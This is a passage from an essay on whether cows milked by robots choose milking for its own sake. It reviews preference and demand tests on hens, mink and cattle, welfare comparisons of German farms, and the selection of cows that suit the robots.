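The correlation of −0.83 would have appeared under almost any explanation, even though it looks like the strongest result in the trial. A cow may come less often because she has less milk, but coming less often also reduces her yield, and farmers rely on this to dry cows off gradually. Goldsmith's *Drying Off Cows in Automatic Milking Systems* describes research in which limiting how often the robot would milk a cow reduced her yield more than cutting her concentrate did. If the Wisconsin cows had come only for pellets and slowly lost interest, their visits would have become rarer, their yields would have fallen as a result, and the correlation would have been just as strong.

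Comparing cows with one another avoids part of this problem, and here the evidence for relief is weaker. If udder pressure kept the cows coming, those that gave the most milk at the start should have kept coming longest. Woodrum Setser and colleagues found no significant relationship, although a sample of 15 cows could reveal only a strong one. They suggest that what matters is how full an udder is for its size, so a high yield in a large udder need not keep a cow coming longer. Cows whose milk yield dropped fastest in the first nine days did stop sooner, but their yield may have dropped because they had already begun to skip visits.

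The pellets were also food, so removing them cut the energy available for making milk. In *Effect of dairy cow personality traits and concentrate allowance on their response*, Schwanke, Dancy and colleagues (2024) gave one group of cows 4.6 kg of concentrate a day in the robot and another group 2.0 kg. The second group ate 2 kg more at the trough, nearly replacing the missing concentrate by weight, but gave 4.4 kg less milk a day after adjustment for the milk's energy content. At that rate, losing 3.6 kg of concentrate would reduce milk yield by about 6 kg. The Wisconsin cows' yield fell by 7.8 kg in their first nine days, though they were later in lactation and might have responded differently.

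This is consistent with relief as the motive, since a cow whose udder fills more slowly has less to relieve. But taking away the bait changed m as well as f. A cow that got the same energy at the trough might have kept visiting for longer than 20 days. Woodrum Setser and colleagues could not measure how much the cows ate there, so they could not tell how much of the loss each one made up.

### Hope and habit

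When a reward stops, an animal that has learned to work for it usually keeps working for a while, then gradually works less. Psychologists call this extinction. In *Social defeat-induced anhedonia*, an experiment on rats that had learned to work for sugar water, healthy animals' responses levelled off after two daily sessions without the reward. Sometimes a burst of extra effort comes first, but *Prevalence of resurgence of destructive behavior when thinning reinforcement schedules* notes that such bursts may be relatively uncommon, so their absence proves little.

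Visits that become rarer over a couple of weeks and then stop are what we would expect from extinction in a cow. She would take longer than the rats' two days because she has far fewer chances to learn. At one or two milkings a day, she makes 17 to 34 unrewarded visits in 17 days, compared with several hundred rewarded visits earlier in the same lactation.

*Gradual extinction prevents the return of fear* explains that extinction is also slower when the reward used to come only some of the time, because a run of failures is then nothing new. Cows milked by robots have that history, because their refused visits brought no feed. In the Wisconsin barn the reward may not have stopped completely either. About 45 cows shared each robot, and most were still getting pellets there, so a cow could sometimes find leftovers in the bowl. The smell might also have kept cows visiting, as *Dairy cows fed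 a low energy diet before dry-off* allows that the sight and smell of concentrate can themselves make a cow keener to eat. Woodrum Setser and colleagues acknowledge that very food-motivated cows may have kept visiting in the hope of a reward.

A cow that hopes for pellets would stop if she knew there were none, whereas an animal acting from habit repeats what it has done before whether or not it still wants the result. Experimenters separate the two by making the reward less valuable and then testing the animal with no reward on offer. In *Goal-directed actions and habits in head-fixed mice*, mice pressed a lever for one flavour of a sweet drink. They then had 45 minutes to fill up on that flavour or another before they got the lever back. Mice that had been trained only briefly pressed less if they had just filled up on the flavour the lever used to deliver, so they had been pressing to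 get it.

*Expected Value of Control and the Motivational Control of Habitual Action* reports that many studies have found that actions do not become habitual even after extensive training, so habit may not explain why a cow kept coming, even after hundreds of visits. Hope that the feed would return seems a more serious rival explanation, at least for the first week or two. It is less plausible for the three cows that were still coming after five weeks. On their last day, those three gave 23 kg of milk on average, against 16 kg for the cows that had stopped by themselves, so they also had more to gain from milking.

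### Who was in the trial, and what stopping meant

The researchers admitted only cows that came to the robot at least 2.2 times a day, were not lame, and did not regularly need fetching. These criteria suited a trial in which cows had to come on their own, but they excluded the cows most likely to dislike milking or to find the walk too hard. If m varies from cow to cow, as Prescott and colleagues' Y-maze results suggested, the trial sampled the upper end of the range. It can show that some cows will come for milking alone, but not what share of a herd would.

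There was also no control group that kept receiving concentrate. Milk yield declines towards the end of lactation even when feeding doesn't change. In the research that Goldsmith describes, cows whose feed and milking permissions stayed the same still had their yield fall by 2.8 kg a day before drying off. The intervals would therefore have lengthened somewhat even if the cows had kept getting concentrate, but it is unknown by how much. The results also come from a single farm, and it is unknown how far they depend on its queues, trough ration and walking distances.

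A cow that stays away from milking for 72 hours may still be uncomfortable, though Woodrum Setser and colleagues take such an absence as a likely sign that she was satisfied to stop. In *The Influence of Milk Leakage, Udder Pressure and Further Risk Factors*, udder pressure nearly doubled in the first 24 hours after the last milking and then fell, but after 72 hours it was still about 39 per cent above its starting level. A cow that stays away on the first day therefore has less reason to go for milking on the third. Her absence shows that relief was not worth the trip, but she could be in a good deal of discomfort if the trip is hard or the milking unpleasant.

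A cow may also be a poor judge of later consequences. The cows that dried themselves off were still giving about 16 kg of milk on their last day. Earlier research cited in the trial report found that cows giving more than 15 litres at that point were 4.8 times as likely as cows giving less than 10 to develop clinical mastitis, a painful udder infection, within 60 days of calving. A cow cannot take that risk into account when she decides to stay in the straw, and the researchers did not follow these cows into their next lactation.

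### How to tell hope from relief

Relief can be a reward. *Cognition of dairy cattle*, a review of how cattle learn, says that reinforcement can work by removing a stimulus as well as by adding one. A cow may have learned to visit the robot because it brings pellets, because it relieves pressure, or both. An experiment therefore has to find out which reward keeps the cow visiting, but doesn't have to separate learned visits from unlearned ones.

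A quick version would use the same method as the mouse experiment. Before giving a cow access to an unbaited robot, the experimenter would let her eat her fill of pellets elsewhere on some days, milk her elsewhere on others, and do neither on the rest. If she visits less after eating, she was hoping for feed. If she visits less after being milked, she was coming to relieve the pressure in her udder. If she visits just as often in all three cases, habit becomes the most likely explanation.

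A slower version would use pairs of cows with similar yields. Both lose their concentrate and get the missing energy at the trough. The robot milks the first cow when she enters, but holds the second for the same length of time without attaching the cups. Staff milk the second cow elsewhere whenever the robot milks her partner. Both cows have lost the same feed and have equally full udders, so their expectation of feed and their habit of visiting should fade at about the same rate. Only the first can get relief by visiting. If she keeps visiting after her partner stops, she is coming for the milking. A third group that keeps its concentrate would show how much visits decline with the end of lactation alone.

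If an experimenter waited for a cow to give up, kept her away for a week and then saw her return with a full udder, that would not settle whether the udder had brought her back. Extinguished behaviour often returns after a break even though nothing has been done to revive it. Bernal-Gamboa, Gámez and Podlesnik (2026), in *Additivity of resurgence and spontaneous recovery*, describe this effect as one of two well-studied forms of relapse.

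Until someone runs a trial of this kind, relief of udder pressure is a plausible reason for many of the Wisconsin visits and probably the best explanation for the visits by cows that kept coming the longest. How much that relief is worth to an average cow is still unknown.

### A need the farm helped to create

If the paired trial came out in favour of relief, the visits would show that milking is good for a cow with a full udder, but her udder is that full partly because of how people have bred and fed her. *Increasing Milk Yield and Negative Energy Balance* attributes the rise in yields over the past century to genetic selection, better feeding and better surroundings. When a cow feeds only her calf, the calf's appetite limits how much milk she makes. *Protection of Dairy Cattle in the EU*, which argues from an animal-advocacy perspective, puts a modern cow's output at six to ten times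 what she would naturally produce for a calf.

Most farms also separate cows from their calves, which removes another way of emptying the udder. *Milkability in dam-calf contact systems*, a review of farms that keep cows and calves together, reports that in most studies where a calf could suckle all day, the machine got over 60 per cent less milk than from cows without calves. Cows may therefore visit the milking robot partly because they have no calf to suckle them.

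The pellets also add to the cows' need to be milked. They bring cows in often, frequent milking keeps yields up, and high yields refill the udder by the next visit. When the Wisconsin farm stopped the pellets, yields nearly halved and most of the cows gave up milking within about three weeks. The months of baiting had probably created some of the need that drew cows to the robot after the pellets stopped.

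A cow that passes the removal test can be worse off than one that fails it. Suppose a full udder is worth −5 to a high-yielding cow. Milking removes that discomfort but is mildly unpleasant in itself, at −1, so m is 4. With effort at 1 and the straw worth 2, she goes in without any pellets, which is better for her, since she ends up at −2 instead of −3. A low-yielding cow's udder bothers her only slightly, at −1, so her m is 0. She stays in the straw and ends up at 1. The high-yielding cow's discomfort both makes her pass the test and leaves her worse off.

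A cow's choice to enter the robot is still good evidence about whether to milk her today, and a farmer who shut her out would hurt her. But it is no evidence that her life is better than it would have been if she produced less milk. Similarly, a person's discomfort on giving up social media would not show that taking it up had been good for them. To judge whether the cow is better off, an observer has to compare her with cows bred and fed differently.

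## Experiments that make animals pay for what they choose

A milking robot's log records that a cow came, but not how much she wanted to. Animal-welfare scientists have tried to get better evidence by setting up the choice themselves, so they know what each option contains and can change how hard it is to get.

The simplest design is a preference test, in which an animal can reach two or more options and a researcher records which it picks or where it spends its time. Scientists have used such tests to study welfare since the early 1970s, according to Fraser and Matthews's *Preference and Motivation Testing*. In 1973, for example, Hughes and Black tested which cage floors hens prefer.

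In *Do hens suffer in battery cages?* (1977), Marian Dawkins gave hens continuous access to a commercial battery cage and a large pen, and found no preference between them. The pen had wood shavings on the floor but was indoors like the cage, and Dawkins thought the hens might not have found the two different enough. When the alternative to the cage was an outside run, the hens clearly preferred the run, although hens used to cages did so only after they had become familiar with it.

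Her next experiments set one preference against another. Dawkins (1978), in *Welfare and the structure of a battery cage*, found that hens preferred a large cage to a small one and a grass floor to a wire one. When they had to choose between space and grass, they chose the small cage with grass. Dawkins (1981), in *Priorities in the cage size and flooring preferences of domestic hens*, reports that, to reach litter, hens even entered cages in which they could hardly turn round.

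These results rank the options but do not show how much any of them matters. A person may always choose tea over coffee and hardly mind when there is only coffee. Patterson-Kane, Pittman and Pajor (2008), in *Operant animal welfare*, credit Dawkins with proposing in 1983 to solve this by borrowing from economics and measuring how hard an animal will work for each option. Dawkins (1990), in *From an animal's point of view*, went further and treated that effort as an index of how the animal feels. She argued that if an animal keeps working for something as the work gets harder, withholding it is "very likely to cause suffering", and people who design housing should provide it first.

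### Reading a demand curve

In a demand test, the experimenter makes a resource harder to get step by step, for example by adding weight to a door, and counts how often the animal still works for it. Suppose a mink can push one door to reach a pool and another to reach some toys. The table gives invented figures for her visits per week.

| Weight of door | Visits to pool | Visits to toys |
|---|---|---|
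| 250 g | 100 | 100 |
| 500 g | 80 | 50 |
| 1,000 g | 64 | 25 |
| 2,000 g | 20 | 0 |

The pool and the toys look equally attractive when the doors are set to 250 g. A difference appears only with heavier doors, and there are several ways to measure it.

The reservation price is the highest price the animal pays, here 2,000 g for the pool and 1,000 g for the toys.

Price elasticity here is the percentage change in visits for each one per cent change in the weight. Researchers usually estimate it as the slope of a graph with both quantities on logarithmic scales. Up to 1,000 g, each doubling of the weight cuts visits to the pool by a fifth, so the elasticity is log 0.8 / log 2, or about −0.32. Each doubling halves visits to the toys, so their elasticity is −1. Demand is inelastic when the elasticity is between 0 and −1, as it is for the pool.

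Consumer surplus is the difference between the most weight the animal would have pushed for its visits and the weight it did push. At the 250 g door, the mink makes 100 visits to the pool a week. She would have made 80 of them at 500 g, 64 at 1,000 g and 20 at 2,000 g, so her weekly surplus is at least 80 × 250 + 64 × 500 + 20 × 1,000 = 72,000 g, or 72 kg. The same calculation for the toys gives 25 kg.

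Elasticity can mislead when reaching a resource already takes effort that the experimenter has not counted. Suppose the mink has to climb to reach the pool, and the climb is as hard for her as pushing 1,000 g. Doubling the door's weight from 250 g to 500 g then raises the total effort only from 1,250 g to 1,500 g. Her visits may barely fall because the total has changed so little, and the pool will look like a necessity. For a cow, walking to the robot and waiting in the queue add to the effort in the same way. Kirkden, Edwards and Broom (2003), in *A theoretical comparison of the consumer surplus and the elasticities of demand*, also criticise elasticity for ignoring how much an animal has to expend to keep up its consumption, and examine consumer surplus as an alternative.

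### Mink and a swimming pool

Fur farms keep mink in wire cages about 90 cm long with a nest box, while wild mink swim and dive for some of their prey. Mason, Cooper and Clarebrough (2001), in *Frustrations of fur-farmed mink*, measured how hard farm-raised mink would work to reach things their cages lacked.

The manuscript *The welfare of fur-farmed mink* describes an experiment in which eight males and eight females each lived alone in a farm cage with seven extra compartments behind one-way doors. One compartment had a pool 1.5 m long, with 20 cm of water. Five others each offered one resource: a raised platform, a box of hay to nest in, toys such as tennis balls, a plastic tunnel, or novel objects such as traffic cones, which the researchers changed daily. The last was empty, to show how hard a mink would work for extra space alone. The researchers weighted the doors with six loads from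 0 to 1.25 kg, each for seven days.

The pool ranked first on every measure. The mink spent the most total effort on it, and it had the highest reservation price, the largest consumer surplus and the least elastic demand. According to a 2025 opinion from the European Food Safety Authority, *Welfare of American mink, red and Arctic foxes, raccoon dog and chinchilla*, the doors in this study weighed up to 3 kg, and the maximum weight the mink pushed averaged 2.0 kg for the pool, 2.1 kg for food and about 1.3 kg for the toys or the tunnel. Mason, Cooper and Clarebrough put a mink's own weight at roughly 2 kg in *Using economic techniques to assess what animals value*.

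The researchers then blocked one compartment at a time for 24 hours and measured cortisol, a stress hormone, in the urine of fourteen of the mink. Cortisol rose by 50 per cent when they could not reach food and by 34 per cent when they could not reach the pool. It did not rise when they could not reach the hay box or the empty compartment, so blocked access alone was not enough to cause the stress. But *To swim or not to swim* (Vinke, Hansen and colleagues, 2008), a review that Cooper co-wrote, cites a later experiment in which mink scrabbled at the blocked entrance to a bath but their cortisol did not rise significantly.

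The pool's lead over other resources also depended on how the researchers measured demand and which alternatives they offered. As doors got heavier, mink visited less often but stayed longer, so a count of visits understates how much they still wanted the resource. Hansen and Jensen avoided this by making mink press a lever to get two minutes of access at a time to either water or a running wheel. The mink worked equally hard for water and the wheel, which Mason had not offered, and harder for either than for an empty box.

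An average also doesn't show that some mink have no interest in water. In one study that Vinke and colleagues review, 14 of the 40 mink that had a bath never went in.

### Cows and a weighted gate

von Keyserlingk, Cestari and colleagues (2017), in *Dairy cows value access to pasture as highly as fresh feed*, ran a similar test on 22 pregnant cows that normally lived indoors. They first trained each cow to push open a gate to reach fresh feed, starting an hour and a half after milking, when cows are keen to eat. The gate began at 7 kg and the researchers added 7 kg a day until she stopped pushing. They then moved the gate so that it led to a pasture 12 m from the barn, and started again at 7 kg. The cows had already spent five days on that pasture, and during this phase they could eat as much fresh feed as they liked indoors.

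On average the cows pushed up to 36.9 kg for feed and 31.2 kg for pasture, and the difference was not statistically significant. They pushed harder for pasture after the evening milking (29.3 kg) than after the morning one (23.6 kg), which fits earlier findings that cows prefer to be outside at night.

The paper's title is a little stronger than its data justify. The reported test statistic implies a 95 per cent confidence interval for the difference from about 2 kg in favour of pasture to 13 kg in favour of feed. Every cow also did the feed test first, so she had more practice at the gate by the time of the pasture test. Even so, a cow that pushes 31 kg to get outside when she has a full trough behind her clearly wants something there, perhaps the grass, the open air or more room. The experiment did not test how hard cows would push to reach an empty space, but *Cows are highly motivated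 to access a grooming substrate* did. Its ten cows pushed about as hard for a mechanical brush as for fresh feed, and less hard for an empty pen.

Once a gate is too heavy for a cow to push, it also cannot show how much more she wants what is behind it. In *Domestic cattle (Bos taurus taurus) are motivated to obtain forage*, Van Os, Mintline and colleagues (2018) fed six beef heifers a grain-based diet with little roughage and six others only hay. Both groups could also push a gate to reach 200 g of hay. The grain-fed heifers should have wanted this hay more, but the two groups gave up at nearly the same weight, 46 and 44 per cent of their body weight. The grain-fed heifers did start sooner, typically within two minutes of the hay's arrival, compared with 76 minutes for the others. On the last day they opened the gate, the grain-fed heifers still went to it almost at once, and the next day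 they did not open it. Van Os and colleagues conclude that they had probably run out of strength.

### What the animal already knows

How much an animal will give up for an option depends on its past experience. Dawkins's hens preferred the run only after they had got used to it. *The Influence of Different Types of Outdoor Access on Dairy Cattle Behavior* reviews studies in which cows chose to spend between 8 and 72 per cent of their available time on pasture. The cows in the study with the lowest figure had grown up indoors.

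In *What do animals want?*, Franks (2019) describes early experiments in which laboratory rats were highly motivated to get opioids. When researchers housed rats in complex surroundings with other rats, the animals avoided the drugs. The early experiments alone might have led someone to conclude that opioids belong in a good life for a rat, but strong demand can be a sign that something is wrong with the housing.

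Vinke and colleagues conclude that swimming water is probably not an innate need for mink but "an incentive that induces its own motivation". On this view, mink want a pool only once they have encountered one, and a mink that has never seen one does not miss it. In support of this, mink that had grown up with a bowl of water and then lost it for four months performed more repetitive, abnormal behaviour than mink that had never had one. Evidence against this view comes from a study cited in the European opinion, in which young mink without a pool spent 29 per cent of their active time on such behaviour, compared with 10 per cent for mink that had a pool from about ten weeks old.

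Researchers usually respond by testing animals whose state and surroundings match those of the animals they want to help. This deals with accidental differences, but it doesn't solve the problem with the rats, because animals from bad housing will still show the wants that bad housing produces. An experimenter would have to test animals from several kinds of housing and see which wants persist across them. Even if a want appears only after an animal has had a resource, taking the resource away may hurt that animal, whether or not others need it.

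Hunger raises a similar difficulty because many studies compare the value of other resources with that of food. Patterson-Kane and colleagues report that hens work as hard for a nest box as they do for food when they haven't eaten for 20 hours. If the hens had gone only two hours without food, their effort for the nest box might have looked far greater by comparison. The comparison is informative only if the experimenter reports how hungry the animals were, and it applies to a farm only if animals there are about as hungry.

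### What else is on offer

Most preference tests depend on the assumption that an animal that takes B twice as often as A will keep to that ratio when a third option, C, appears. Bateson (2004), in *Mechanisms of decision-making and the interpretation of choice tests*, explains that the ratio can change because options can substitute for or complement each other. Mink might have worked harder for toys, for example, if they had had no pool. They also tended to use the raised platform to dry off after swimming, so it may have been worth less to them without the pool.

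How an animal compares options can also affect its choice. Suppose it has two kinds of bedding. A scores 40 for comfort and 20 for cleanliness, and B scores 20 and 40. Now add a third kind, C, which scores 30 and 10. An animal that adds up the scores gets 60 for both A and B, with or without C. An animal that ranks the beddings on each quality and adds the ranks also starts with a tie, because A and B each have a first and a second place. Once C is added, A still has a first and a second, but B has a first and a third, so the animal prefers A even though neither A nor B has changed.

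Bateson lists experiments in which a third option shifted the choices of honeybees, starlings, gray jays and hummingbirds. All concerned food, and nobody had yet shown the effect for housing. In practice, researchers can test an animal with the alternatives it will have on the farm and check directly whether one resource replaces another. Hansen and Jensen checked this by giving mink free use of the running wheel while making them work harder for water. The mink did not use the wheel more, so at least those two resources did not replace each other.

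A measurement of how much a cow wants to enter a milking robot applies only to the barn where it was taken, because it depends on what she can get there without entering.

### Working for free food

Demand tests assume that animals would rather avoid effort, but animals sometimes work for food they could get without working. Biologists call this contrafreeloading. The hay-fed heifers in the Van Os experiment had unlimited hay in an open trough and still pushed the gate about twelve times a day to get more hay.

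*Goats work for food in a contrafreeloading task* gives two explanations for why an animal works for food it could get freely. It may want information about where food is, in case the easy supply runs out, or it may find controlling its surroundings rewarding. Franks concludes that economic methods mismeasure some of what animals value. If a bored animal enjoys pushing a door, part of what the experimenter records as effort is a benefit to the animal. The test also gives the animal something to learn and decide before it has worked for anything, so it is a poor way to measure how much an animal in a barren cage would value having any choice at all.

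This objection weakens single figures more than comparisons. If a cow enjoys pushing, she enjoys it equally whether feed or an empty pen lies beyond the gate, so the difference between the maximum weights she pushes in the two cases still reflects the feed. The heifers also treated free hay as their main source, going to the gate before the open trough in only 8 per cent of observations, compared with 57 per cent for the grain-fed group. But an experimenter who had only their maximum weights would have concluded that an animal with unlimited hay needs more hay as badly as one that gets hardly any.

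### Pleasure and health

Mason and colleagues took the mink's effort as evidence about welfare because pleasure plays a key part in motivating choice. But how much an animal wants something can differ from how much it likes it, and the effort it makes to open a weighted door measures only how much it wants what is on the other side.

Researchers can respond by observing what animals do once the door opens. Young mink with access to water play more, and animals do not usually play under stress. Kirkden and Pajor (2006), in *Using preference, motivation and aversion tests to ask scientific questions*, recommend combining demand tests with other measures of welfare for similar reasons. Play and cortisol do not measure pleasure directly either, but an animal that works hard for something, plays when it gets it and shows stress when it loses it probably enjoys it.

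An animal can also enjoy something that harms it later. Dogs eat chocolate, which poisons them. Animals can also ignore something that would help them. Pigs in one study did not try to reach rubber mats, although such mats help them stay at a comfortable temperature. Bateson gives two reasons to expect such mistakes on farms: captive animals live in surroundings that evolution did not prepare them for, and selective breeding may have weakened their ability to choose well. She also reports the welfare scientist Christine Nicol's reply that giving an animal what it wants may still be best for it, as long as this does not severely damage its physical health.

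That condition is close to the standard that Dawkins now defends. In *What Do Animals Want?*, Dawkins (2012) defines good welfare as animals being healthy and having what they want. She no longer bases her argument on feelings, because she thinks nobody understands consciousness well enough, and scientists can measure both health and what animals want.

Health comes first because it can show when an animal has chosen something that harms it. Children never want to go to the dentist, as Dawkins puts it, and a hen or a cow has even less idea of what will happen to her body next month. A vet can count infections and lame animals without relying on what the animals chose. Hens preferred the outside run, but Dawkins points out that free-range chickens die at much higher rates than those kept indoors or in cages.

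The second requirement guards against the opposite mistake. Defenders of fur farming cite the good health and breeding success of farmed mink as proof that they have adapted to cages. The weighted doors measure how hard mink will push to reach something they want, which health and breeding records do not show.

The standard does not settle how much illness is acceptable in exchange for a freely chosen life outdoors. Dawkins (2023), in *Farm animal welfare*, calls for research on working farms to find the best balance. The standard is also of little help in judging wants that the system itself has trained. A healthy cow that has learned to like the milking stall because she gets pellets there meets both requirements if she can enter it freely.

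### A demand test of milking

An experimenter could apply these methods to the robot by putting a weighted gate in front of the stall and adding weight until the cow stayed away. On some days she would be milked in the stall, and on others she would stay there just as long without being milked. If she gives up at 30 kg when she will be milked and at 12 kg when she will not, milking makes her willing to push 18 kg more, or 18 kg less if the figures are reversed.

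The cow should find the same small ration of pellets in the stall each time, whether or not the robot is going to milk her. Without pellets, a cow that dislikes being shut in might refuse even the lightest gate on both milking and non-milking days, leaving nothing to compare. With too many, she might push to the limit of her strength on both. The experimenter should also record how soon she goes to the gate, in case that differs between the two kinds of day when the weight she will push does not.

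The animal must be equally hungry on both kinds of day, with the same trough ration and the same time since her last meal. The length of the queue, the companions she leaves behind and whatever lies beyond the exit must also be the same, since she would go through a gate onto fresh grass just to reach the grass. She needs equal experience of both kinds of visit and a signal, such as a coloured panel, so that she knows which kind is coming.

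The experimenter needs to take the most care in controlling how full the cow's udder is. Each comparison should take place the same number of hours after her last milking, at a similar daily yield. The experimenter should then repeat it at longer intervals to see whether she values milking more as milk builds up. Staff would have to milk her soon after any visit in which she wasn't milked, or she would start the next day's test with a fuller udder. A vet would also have to check her udder and feet over some months, because the experimenter cannot tell from the weight she pushes whether the milking she works for will make her ill.

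## Whether robot milking is good for the cows that choose it

The gate test would show how much a cow wants to be milked, but she could want to enter the robot and still do badly on a farm that has one. Researchers can study how well she does by looking at her health, behaviour and stress hormones rather than counting her visits.

Sources differ on how much research there is on the welfare of robot-milked cows. DeLaval, which makes milking robots, quotes one of its own researchers in the press release *Human interaction critical for Animal Welfare on robotic farms* as saying that there are very few welfare studies after more than 30 years of automatic milking. Holloway, Wilkinson and Bear (2014), in *Robotic milking technologies and renegotiating situated ethical relationships on UK dairy farms*, instead describe many contradictory findings and expect the outcome to depend on the farm and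 the farmer. Both may be right, since many studies cover a single measure, such as udder infections, and few assess the cows' overall welfare.

### A comparison of 32 German farms

*Impact of Automation Level of Dairy Farms in Northern and Central Germany* (Lavrijsen-Kromwijk, Demba and colleagues, 2024) scored 32 farms on automation, with up to two points each for milking, feeding, removing dung and bedding the cubicles. Ten farms had little or no automation, ten were semi-automated and twelve were highly automated. One assessor then visited every farm and scored it with Welfare Quality, a European protocol that combines 27 measures, most of them taken from the animals, into scores from 0 to 100 and an overall grade.

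The overall grades hardly differed. Twenty-nine farms got the second-best of four grades. Three got the grade below, and of these, two had little or no automation and one was highly automated. No farm could get the top grade because none let its cows graze. The health scores were also close, but some behaviour scores differed more.

| Average score | Little or no automation | Semi-automated | Highly automated |
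|---|---|---|---|
| Health | 39.2 | 41.8 | 41.6 |
| Behaviour overall | 29.3 | 31.6 | 38.5 |
| Relationship with people | 56.9 | 70.6 | 74.6 |
| Emotional state | 48.9 | 51.1 | 69.4 |

The score for relationship with people depends on how close a person can get before a cow moves away. The score for emotional state is the assessor's impression of the herd's body language, recorded using 20 descriptive terms. This second score is easier to bias because the assessor almost certainly knew which farms had a lot of machinery.

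These results concern automation in general, so their implications for milking have to be inferred. The averages in the study imply that about 20 farms had milking robots, so roughly eight or more of them were outside the highly automated group. Most of those were probably semi-automated, and semi-automated farms scored almost the same for emotional state as farms with little or no automation. If robot milking alone made cows much more content, the semi-automated farms should have scored higher. Only the highly automated farms, which included all those with bedding robots, scored much higher. Lavrijsen-Kromwijk and colleagues also credit the bedding and hourly dung scraping with the cleaner legs on these farms and the absence of severely lame cows.

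Robot milking is a more plausible cause of the cows' better relationship with people. Staff on a robot farm don't drive the whole herd to be milked two or three times a day, so cows mostly meet people who are walking slowly among them. The score was already about 14 points higher on semi-automated farms, though with so few farms the difference was not statistically significant.

When Lavrijsen-Kromwijk and colleagues grouped the farms by milking system alone, farms with robots scored significantly higher for behaviour than farms with conventional milking (35.4 against 29.6), but the farm with the lowest behaviour score of all 32 had a robot. The two groups did not differ significantly in health score (41.4 with robots, 40.8 without) or in the share of cows with a high cell count in their milk, a sign of udder infection (14.4 per cent with robots, 13.2 without). Farmers who can afford robots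 may also differ from their neighbours in other ways that matter to cows.

### Stress, kicking and rank

Several earlier studies cited in the German paper compared cows milked by robots with cows milked in conventional parlours. They found no significant differences in cortisol, heart rate, or stepping and kicking during milking. This is some evidence that the robot is no more stressful than the parlour, but cows could dislike both equally.

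Breitmeier, Brügemann and colleagues (2026), in *Inferring associations among behavior, hormonal, neurotransmitter and IgA responses of dairy cows*, took blood from 315 cows on five German robot farms. Cortisol averaged 4.7 nanograms per millilitre in the two weeks after calving and 4.9 about six months later. It averaged 28.3 in ten cows that the same team sampled in a restraining crush after hoof trimming. The cows in the robot herds were therefore far below that level of acute stress when sampled. However, they were standing at a feeding gate, not in the robot, and the study had no parlour herd for comparison.

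The robots' records are more informative about the milking itself. Over three days these cows averaged 3.1 visits a day and kicked off the milking cups 0.13 times a day, or about once every eight days. Cows that found the cups painful would probably have kicked them off more often. The figures varied widely, which suggests that a minority of cows did most of the kicking.

Manufacturers argue that robots are easier on low-ranking cows because the herd no longer has to move together. *Dairy farming technologies and the agency of cows* (Kramer and Bovenkerk, 2024) reports more mixed evidence from fieldwork on ten Dutch farms and a cow sanctuary. Cows struggled with one another for access to milking robots, feed boxes and brushes. They also pushed and shoved in parlour waiting areas, where a moving fence drove them towards a narrow entrance.

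A low-ranking cow may suffer in either system. In a parlour, she is milked at the usual time but crowded together with cows she would rather avoid. A robot lets her keep her distance, but Bach and Cabrera's account of the queue suggests that she may wait longest for her turn.

### When one cow stops coming

Lame cows come to the robot less readily than sound ones, so staff have to fetch them more often. A manufacturer interviewed by Holloway, Bear and Wilkinson (2014), in *Re-capturing bovine life*, said that making a robot work depends a great deal on how the farmer feeds the cows and cares for their feet.

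This makes visits useful even when we don't know why a cow comes. The cow from the first section (milking −2, pellets 6, effort 1, straw 2) goes in because a visit is worth 3 to her and the straw only 2. If a sore foot raises the effort to 3, or a fever lowers the value of the pellets to 4, a visit is worth only 1 and she stays in the straw. Her absence is then a good reason to check her feet and temperature, even though her earlier visits didn't show whether she liked being milked.

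A herd's visit rate and a change in one cow's visits therefore support different inferences. Unlike a comparison between herds, comparing a cow with herself over a few days holds most things constant, including how much she likes milking and how far the robot is from her bed. If cow number 31 usually comes three times a day and came once yesterday, the farmer has learned something about her health, even if three visits a day is no evidence that she enjoys them.

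A drop in visits is still only a reason to examine the cow. Visits also fall in late lactation, and they fell in the Belgian herd when the weather was hot and the fields were far away. One farmer told Holloway and colleagues that he looks each morning for cows with low activity or an unusual drop in milk yield. He then inspects the cow and takes her temperature if he isn't sure. The robot and activity collars give him activity and yield figures for every animal.

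A strong bait makes the warning less sensitive. If the pellets are worth 9 to the same cow, a visit on her sore foot is worth −2 + 9 − 3 = 4, so she still comes. A gate that keeps her from the trough until she has passed the robot has a similar effect. The more a farmer does to bring cows in, the worse a cow has to feel before she stops coming, so a steady visit rate is weaker evidence of health on a farm that gives more pellets.

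### How a herd becomes willing

Cows have to learn to use a robot. Kaarlenkaski (2023), in *Cows and Humans as Technology Users*, describes how both cows and farmers in Finland found this difficult. Qi, Heinsius and colleagues (2025), in *Transitioning dairy cows to automatic milking*, tested whether extra training with grain helped when a herd of 181 cows moved to robots. All the cows got basic training, and 110 first had repeated chances to approach and enter the robot for grain at their own pace.

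The extra training made no overall difference to how the cows used the robot in the next four weeks, but a cow's response to it predicted her later visits. The longest daily gap between visits averaged 10.2 hours for the 54 cows that entered or walked through the robot during training, 12.3 hours for the 50 that only investigated it, and 14.9 hours for the six that never approached it. These gaps shortened over the four weeks, which indicates that many of the cows were still learning. Qi and colleagues conclude that some cows struggle to learn to enter and might need more help. A cow can therefore fail to come even if she doesn't mind being milked.

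A farmer can also get a willing herd by selling the reluctant cows, as in the earlier example of ten cows. The average longest interval across the 110 trained cows was about 11.4 hours, but it would have been 10.2 hours if the farmer had kept only the 54 that entered during training.

Some farmers deliberately remove cows that don't suit the robot. One told Holloway and colleagues that cows that want milking only once a day are no use for a robot and that he was "slowly but surely weeding them out". Such cows may go to a farm with a conventional parlour or to slaughter. Other farmers are less strict. Kramer and Bovenkerk saw a farmer who kept driving one cow to the robot because she would not visit it otherwise, and some of the parlour farmers they met had kept uncooperative cows for a long time.

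Selection can also work through breeding. Piwczyński, Grzesiak and colleagues (2026), in *Modeling the Adaptation of Dairy Cows to Automatic Milking Systems*, used records of 796 cows in their first lactation on seven Polish farms to build a "robotic adaptability index", scaled from 0 to 100 to make it easier to use in breeding. Before rescaling, the index is

0.30 × E − 0.97 × A − 0.96 × T,

where E is how much milk the cow gives per minute in the stall, A is how many attempts the robot needs to attach the cups, and T is how long attaching them takes. Each is measured in standard deviations from the average cow.

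A cow one standard deviation above average on both A and T loses 1.93 points, while one equally far above average on E gains only 0.30, so the index mostly measures how easily the robot can attach the cups. The formula doesn't include how often a cow comes to be milked or any measure of whether she likes it. A high score may still be good for a cow, since quick attachment shortens the time she spends shut in the stall. But a breeder who selected for high scores would be fitting cows to the robot, and might increase the number of trouble-free milkings without learning anything about the cows' preferences.

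An average visit rate reflects both what cows are like and what the farm has done to get cows that visit. Breitmeier and colleagues reported an average of 3.1 visits a day, but only for cows still in their herds about six months after the first blood sample. Any cow that left during that time because she would not use the robot was excluded from the average.

### What kind of freedom it is

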